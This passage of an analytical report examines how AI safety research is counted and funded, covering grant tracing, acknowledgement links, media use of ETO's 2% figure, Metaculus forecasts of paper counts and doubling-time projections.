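Money can also pass through several funds before it reaches a researcher. According to EA Funds' *July 2021* (2021), the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on risks to humanity's future, received $675,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher paid from that money would normally thank only the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's public reports are also incomplete. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and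 that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million of that, asked to be left out.

General support, which pays for an organization rather than a project, is the hardest kind of funding to trace. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety that year. Nobody can say which of OpenAI's papers that grant paid for. Other grants produce datasets, software or training courses instead of papers, and only 1% of the datasets published since 2015 have both a funder and a grant number in OpenAlex.

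### What the links show for safety research

The three-conference study described earlier also searched the first page and acknowledgements of about 2,300 of its safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, programs and funders. A language model then checked each match. About 600 papers (26%) had a verified link to at least one name on the list. Of these, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

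A link often means a salary from an AI company rather than a grant. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A paper without a link may still have been funded, since a university team with an ordinary public grant for computer science would have no link.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to the dedicated safety community. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text was available did (16%). Only 145 of the 945 papers added between those years (15%) had such a link.

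Missing links are unlikely to change this much. If the search found only half of the real links in 2026, the true number would be 300, which is less than a third of the papers. For most papers to have a link, the search would have to have missed more than two-thirds of the real links, but the study estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. However, the list of names may not include newer organizations. At least 24 safety organizations started in 2024, and leaving any of them out would make the linked share appear to fall faster than it did.

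### Grants compared with arXiv papers

The 2026 history of the field, whose arXiv searches were described earlier, also collected 79 itemized grants and program budgets worth about $764 million. It compared the number of papers in each research direction with the number its funding would predict, based on the average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its $1 million in grants would predict, while governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations had fewer than predicted.

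The interpretability figure depends heavily on how the history categorized the grants. Its largest category, at $326 million, is "field-building", which includes fellowships and funds that support people working in every research direction. If 5% of that money supported interpretability, its funding would rise from about $1 million to about $17 million, and the gap would shrink from 37-fold to about twofold. The grant total also excludes company salaries and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

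The history cautions that its arXiv counts are only a proxy for research activity, for the reasons given earlier, and that any explanation of why money and papers diverge is an interpretation. It also warns that its grant totals mix money already spent with announced budgets. This matters most for evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can do. The history lists $96.7 million for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, but $56 million of it covers four or five years of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes' budgets.

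Training from human feedback is the clearest case of publication growth without grants. The number of arXiv papers on it surged, as described earlier, but the history lists no itemized grants for it.

### Did funding cause the growth?

The usual argument is that funding caused the growth in papers because the growth followed a rise in funding. This holds only if the funded people wrote the additional papers and would not have written them without the funding.

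Whether funding rose depends on which funders are counted. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and fell to about $46 million in 2023. Its 2024 spending was $28 million according to its grants database and about $50 million by its own account. Over the same three years, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 31 to 370. Total itemized grants rose from $242 million in 2022–2023 to $335 million since, mainly because governments began to fund the field.

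It is easy to find a delay that links funding to papers, because funding rose several times and the number of papers rose sharply only once. Papers take time, so the 2021 funding peak could have produced the 2024 jump, but the same three-year delay would mean the 2017 peak produced only the 26 papers of 2020.

Dating errors make a short delay between grants and papers even harder to establish. If a database dated 30% of papers a year early, as in the earlier example, part of the 2024 jump would appear in 2023, too soon for that year's grants to have caused it. The jump also followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the founding of the British and American safety institutes a year later. Silva and Oduro note that the jump fits accounts that place safety's institutional rise in 2023. ChatGPT could have attracted funders and researchers separately, so funding and publications could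 have risen together without either causing the other.

Most of the researchers who wrote the additional papers have no link to the dedicated safety community, which limits how much of the growth that community's grants can have caused directly. The indirect effect could be larger. A grant can pay for a method, a benchmark or a summer school that later brings in researchers with other funding. Their papers would never mention the grant, so acknowledgements cannot be used to confirm or rule out this effect.

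Some growth would have happened without safety grants because AI research as a whole was growing. If ETO's safety articles had only kept pace with AI research after 2017, there would have been about 4,900 in 2022 instead of 9,100, so general growth accounts for roughly 39% of the increase. It explains far less of the conference trend, where accepted papers rose 4.5-fold from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the 9 safety papers in 2019 would have grown to 41 in 2025, but there were 744.

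AI writing tools may also have raised output per researcher. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers who adopt them post 36% more preprints on arXiv. It also cites a rebuttal that found similar increases in simulations where the tools had no effect. Any such gain would raise the number of safety papers without extra funding, though it would not change their share of AI research if all AI researchers adopted the tools equally.

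Funders also choose people who are likely to succeed. A researcher with a good record and a clear plan is more likely to win a grant, and also more likely to publish without one.

### What missing links do to a cost per paper

If a funder spends $10 million and 100 papers result, the true cost is $100,000 per paper. If a search finds only half of those papers, the cost appears to be $200,000 per paper. The measured cost equals the true cost times precision divided by recall. OpenAlex scored 0.95 for precision and 0.64 for recall in the hand check, so the measured cost would be about 48% too high.

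Comparisons between funding programs can be completely wrong because some kinds of support leave more links in publication records than others. In this invented example, two programs each spend $10 million.

| | University grants | Fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that resulted | 100 | 125 |
| True cost per paper | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Papers the search finds | 80 | 50 |
| Measured cost per paper | $125,000 | $200,000 |

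The fellowships are the better value but look far worse. Counting papers that would have appeared anyway causes the opposite error, making a grant look like better value than it is. If 60 of the 100 university papers would have been written without the grant, the $10 million paid for only 40 additional papers at $250,000 each, twice the measured cost.

Open Philanthropy's yearly totals for AI safety add up to about $304.5 million, and 120 conference papers credit it as a funder. The same division with these real figures gives an absurd $2.5 million a paper. The money also paid for policy institutes, training programs and work published elsewhere, so the result is almost useless for judging the value of a grant.

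### The missing comparison group

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses a comparison group to estimate the effect of safety funding on research output. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist, looked for published comparison groups, controls or follow-ups of rejected applicants and found none. Coefficient Giving has reportedly assessed the effect of MATS in detail but has not released the results.

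MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker with 584 entries on fellows' papers and citations to compare fellows with one another. From this, one can tell who publishes most, but not whether the fellowship made a difference. MATS also surveys its alumni, but warns that those who answer tend to be the most engaged, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

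Some of the data for a better study exist. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, the first to go through a central review. An analyst could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. The Long-Term Future Fund could do the same, because it accepted half of the applications that passed its initial screening.

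Such a study would count every paper by each applicant, so missing funding acknowledgements would not matter. But it would depend on telling apart authors with similar names. In early 2026, OpenAlex split about 3.2 million author profiles because each had combined different people's work.

The groups would also have to be fairly large. With 100 people in each group and about half of them publishing, chance alone could produce a gap of 14 percentage points, so MATS would probably need to pool several cohorts. Some rejected applicants will join other fellowships, so the comparison would understate the effect of MATS relative to no fellowship.

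## What the errors do to forecasts and campaign claims

Most people who see the 2% figure see it in a news story, policy paper or fundraising appeal, without the definition and warnings that ETO published with it. Large errors in the count may not change the conclusion that safety research is small, but they usually make a forecast of its growth unreliable.

### How the 2% figure spread

In its April 2024 post, ETO called the 2% an estimate and noted that it left out unpublished research and articles available only in Chinese. ETO didn't warn until it updated the figures in 2025 that its definition of safety was very broad and that the classifier mislabels some papers. It called safety research "a drop in the bucket" in both posts, so the strong language did not begin with journalists.

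Semafor mentioned the broad definition and the unpublished research, but not the restriction to English titles and abstracts, which means its 1% figure for China covers only part of what Chinese authors publish. It also reported that ETO's parent, CSET, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. ETO's broad definition raises the count, which works against any interest the funder might have in making safety look neglected.

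DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (5 April 2024) changes 2% to "less than 2%" in its text, although ETO's own totals give 2.5%. It also puts the American and Chinese shares of safety articles beside Semafor's 5% and 1%, without noting that the former cover 2017–2022 and the latter 2017–2021.

DailyAI's most misleading change was to present the figure as a measure of "the industry's research focus". Companies contribute very little to ETO's count. In its newest tables, the ten companies with the most safety articles have at most 1,787 between them, about 3% of the world total. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, is on that list with 93 articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

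The two outlets drew different policy conclusions from the same number. DailyAI wrote that the study shows universities, governments, companies and funders need to spend more on safety, a recommendation that isn't in ETO's post. Semafor's reporter argued that elected officials would achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar estimate, that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The paper, whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024, cites two sources for this. One is the Almanac's safety page, consulted on 12 February 2024, two months before ETO's post. The other is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a CSET brief on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system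 its goals). Both sources come from CSET, so neither independently confirms the other.

A range suits the evidence better than a single figure, but Bengio and colleagues give no definition, years or language restriction for theirs. They use this share of papers as a proxy for a share of resources, to support the claim that humanity puts far more resources into making AI powerful than into making it safe. Later they ask companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

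*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, cites Bengio and colleagues for the claim that safety research is lagging. It doesn't give the number, so its readers can't tell that a count of papers was part of the evidence.

| Who gave the figure | English only | Unpublished work left out | Broad definition | Labelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
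| ETO, 2024 | Stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Semafor | Not stated | Stated | Stated | Not stated |
| DailyAI | Not stated | Partly | Partly, as a list of topics | Not stated |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ETO, 2025 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |

### The argument that safety is neglected

Advocates who cite the share usually reason like this:

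1. Only a few percent of AI papers are about safety.
2. The share of papers is roughly the share of effort.
3. The papers counted address the risks that worry the advocates.
4. A few percent is too little for risks of that size.

They conclude that safety research is neglected and deserves more money or stronger regulation.

The claim that safety research is a small share of AI papers holds up well. ETO's latest estimate is about 3%, and if it were off by a factor of three in either direction, the true share would still be between 1% and 9%. The forum posts and company reports that databases miss are too few to change this.

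This defence applies only to claims about the size of safety's share. It doesn't support the claim that safety is failing to catch up, because a threefold error could make a rapidly rising share look flat. The defence also weakens as the share grows. Safety reached 8.3% of accepted papers at two of the largest machine learning conferences in 2026, and three times that would be about a quarter.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. ETO warns that published research is only one indicator of activity in a technology, and an incomplete one. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), a study of arXiv submissions, treats paper counts as evidence of workload and visibility, and uses separate evidence, such as reported proofs or code, to assess scientific contribution.

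Safety can make up a much larger share of a company's papers than of its spending. In an invented example, a company spends $950 million on making its models more capable and publishes 10 papers about that work, keeping the rest private because it is commercially valuable. It spends $50 million on safety and publishes 40 papers. Safety accounts for 80% of its papers but 5% of its spending.

Publication counts also miss some safety work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) found 80 relevant papers from three leading companies between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year. They point out that companies may have good reasons to withhold some research, since it could help attackers get around safeguards. Without spending figures from the companies, nobody can tell which of the two errors is larger.

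The broad definition causes a different problem for advocates who care mainly about catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on control (keeping a possibly hostile AI system from doing damage), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined. That is 1.3% of their 2,182 safety papers and 0.04% of all the papers they examined. The three-conference study puts 101 of its 2,328 safety papers under the same four headings. It includes papers from 2026, which explains some of the difference, but the two sets of labels probably differ as well.

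Counting only those four subjects is too strict, because many people study interpretability or alignment training in order to keep control of advanced systems. Counting all of Silva and Oduro's safety papers gives 3.1%, so the share of conference papers relevant to catastrophic risk lies between 0.04% and 3.1%, depending on the definition. ETO's definition is broader still, so a campaigner against extinction risk who quotes its 2% figure is probably understating how neglected research on that risk is.

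ETO's definition better matches the research that Bengio and colleagues say needs more money. Their list includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias, all of which ETO counts. It also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which are a tiny part of any published count.

Work outside the databases matters far more to these narrow subjects than to safety as a whole. If forums and company websites held 500 research-quality studies on Silva and Oduro's four subjects, adding them would multiply the count of 28 by almost 19, yet the subjects would still make up less than 1% of the enlarged set. Checking the claim that "almost nobody studies AI control" therefore requires looking beyond conferences, which isn't necessary for the claim that it is a small part of AI research.

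The final premise is that a few percent is too little, but a count of papers can't establish that. Safety's share of AI papers falls whenever hospitals publish more papers on AI and medical images, even if safety research and the dangers stay the same. The effect of another grant depends on how much work on the problem already exists and how much remains. Semafor's reporter made a related point by asking how many papers on car safety existed before the Model T.

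Nobody has also measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the protection gained from a month of it as the main unknown. If a little research gives a lot of protection, 3% might be enough, but if much more is needed, even a third of all budgets might not be. Better databases would not settle how much is needed, which is the main disagreement between people who accept that safety's share is small.

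### Forecasting questions about paper counts

Some forecasts are scored against these counts. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has run several versions of *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020). "E-prints" means preprints on arXiv, and the number of arXiv search results for the terms in a given period decides the outcome.

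| Period | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 287 | 239–339 | 260 |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 583 | 495–690 | 560 |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,184–1,763 | 1,211 |
| 2021 through 2026 | 7,121 | 4,700–10,100 | due 31 December 2026 |
| February 2021 to February 2031 | 14,370 | 8,400–23,400 | due February 2031 |

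The middle half for 2021–2026 dates from slightly earlier, when the median on Metaculus was 7,063.

All three results fell within the middle half of the forecasts but below the median. Forecasters also overestimated paper counts on other subjects. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 settled questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated counts of papers. Prieto cautioned that a six-month count may depend more on conference deadlines than on real growth. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the bias may have changed since.

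To reach the forecast for 2021–2026, the annual number of preprints would have to grow about 30% a year from the 560 in the one-year question. Subtracting those 560 from the two-year result leaves about 650 for the second year, an increase of roughly 16%. At that rate, the six-year total would be only about 5,000, though still within the middle half of the forecast.

A different list of search terms could change the outcome much more than that. The combined search in the 2026 history found 351 safety papers on arXiv in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, or about 8,000 over the five years if growth was steady. Even if 2026 only matched 2025, the total would be near 12,000, well above the middle half of the forecasts. Forecasters could therefore predict the field's growth correctly and still get the total wrong because they expected a different search.

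*AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, shows how much the search terms matter. It searched papers from 2000 to 2022 for the exact phrase "AI Safety".

| Source | Results for "AI Safety" | Results for "Artificial Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 67 | 50,513 |
| OpenAlex | 55 | 53,248 |
| Google Scholar | 265 | 604,970 |

The essay used arXiv and Google Scholar results to estimate that safety makes up about 0.072% of AI research, nearly 30 times less than ETO's 2%. Most safety papers don't use the exact phrase it searched for. The forecasting questions used a broader search that includes interpretability and explainability. That search had found 1,557 papers on arXiv by the end of 2021, 23 times as many as the phrase alone.

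The essay then compared results from the two searches. It used the exact phrase to put the current ratio of safety to AI papers at 1 to 754, used the broader search to project a ratio of about 1 to 45 for 2031, and called this an improvement. The broader search gives a current ratio of about 1 to 32 (50,513/1,557), so the same projection implies that safety's share will fall.

The choice of database can also decide a close result. The count of 1,211 for 2021–2023 was only 27 above the bottom of the forecasts' middle half. If Metaculus had used a database that lacked 24% of the 2021 preprints, the gap Miura found for computer science in OpenAlex, the count would have been about 1,090, below that range. A forecasting question is safest when it specifies in advance the exact search, the database, the date of the count, and what happens if any of them changes.

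### Projecting growth five years ahead

A growth factor becomes a forecast when someone assumes that the same growth will continue. People usually express this growth as a doubling time.

Doubling time = years covered × log 2 ÷ log(growth factor)

ETO's second count grew 4.12-fold in five years, so its doubling time is 5 × log 2 ÷ log 4.12, or about two and a half years. The doubling time from the conference counts is about one year.

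| Count | Papers or growth measured | Growth factor over five years | Doubling time | 100 papers become, after five more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | growth of 312% | 4.12 | 2.4 years | 412 |
| Three conferences, 2020–2025 | 26 to 744 | 28.6 | 1.03 years | 2,860 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | 34 to 1,282 | 37.7 | 0.95 years | 3,770 |

The conference projections soon become implausible. Under them, the three conferences would accept about 21,300 safety papers in 2030, which would be 52% of all accepted papers if the total kept growing at its 2020–2025 rate. The same calculation for Silva and Oduro's ten conferences gives 83%. Safety papers started from a tiny base and can't keep outpacing the total by this much for long, because their share can't exceed 100%.

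Most of the gap between the projections comes from differences in definition. Silva and Oduro's growth factor is 9.2 times ETO's, a difference of 3.2 doublings. The table gives a rough breakdown of the gap.

| Reason for the gap | Multiplies growth by | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition: safety alone instead of safety and ethics | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Faster growth of conferences than of AI research as a whole | 1.3 | 0.4 |
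| Everything else, including different years and database errors | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 9.2 | 3.2 |

The definition row comes from adding ethics papers to Silva and Oduro's safety count, which lowers its growth factor from 37.7 to 7.1. The conference row compares the 2.9-fold growth of accepted papers with the 2.2-fold growth ETO found for all AI articles in 2017–2022. Neither adjustment exactly matches ETO's definition or years, so the split is approximate. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out and barely affect the last row.

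The earlier tests of ETO's classifier support the same conclusion. They allowed true growth of anywhere from threefold to sevenfold over five years, which implies a doubling time between 3.2 and 1.8 years. At those rates, 100 papers would become 300 to 700 in five years, a wide range for a forecast but still far below 2,860. Errors in the conference counts don't explain the difference either. Adding the 15 papers for 2020 considered earlier would lengthen Silva and Oduro's doubling time only from 0.95 to 1.06 years.

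Steady doubling is a weak model for the growth of a subject like this in any case. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly, but many large topics stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years. Papers with a language-model keyword numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

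The growth of safety research at the three conferences looks more like a surge. The number of safety papers rose 3.7-fold between 2023 and 2024 but only twofold the following year. Safety's share of accepted papers grew by a factor of 1.46 in 2025 and 1.37 in 2026. A five-year average smooths out both the jump and the slowdown, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the window includes 2024. ETO's factor of 4.12 covers a period ending in 2023, before the jump.

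Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict surges. They set the thresholds of a warning rule using papers from 2017 to 2021 and tested it on surges in 2023–2025. It caught 63% of the surges, and 27% of its warnings were correct. Picking topics at random would have been right 13.5% of the time, or half as often. The rule might help someone decide which topics to watch, but it can't supply a growth rate for a budget.

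A forecaster could avoid the worst of these problems by projecting the share instead of the count and by giving separate results for several time windows and definitions. A share can't exceed 100%, and a single doubling time for safety research mostly reflects which papers and years the analyst chose.

### What a trend claim should state

Five details would let a reader judge most claims about the growth of AI safety research:

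- The database and the date of the copy. ETO's American share fell between releases partly because the records had changed.
- The definition of safety, with a few examples of what it leaves out. The list of search terms or the instructions to the classifier should be public too.
- The denominator. It can be anything from all English-language articles about AI to the papers accepted at a few conferences.
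- The checked sample. This means how many randomly chosen papers people read, including papers that the program had rejected, and what error rates they found.
- The last complete year. Growth figures should end there, with later years shown separately.

These details are too long for a headline, but a footnote to the "2%" from ETO's second count could give them roughly as follows. In ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, as it stood for the 2025 update, 2–3% of English-language AI articles from 2018–2023 were about safety, broadly defined to include bias, robustness and explainability. ETO hasn't published the classifier's error rates on a random sample of AI papers, and the count for 2023 may still rise.
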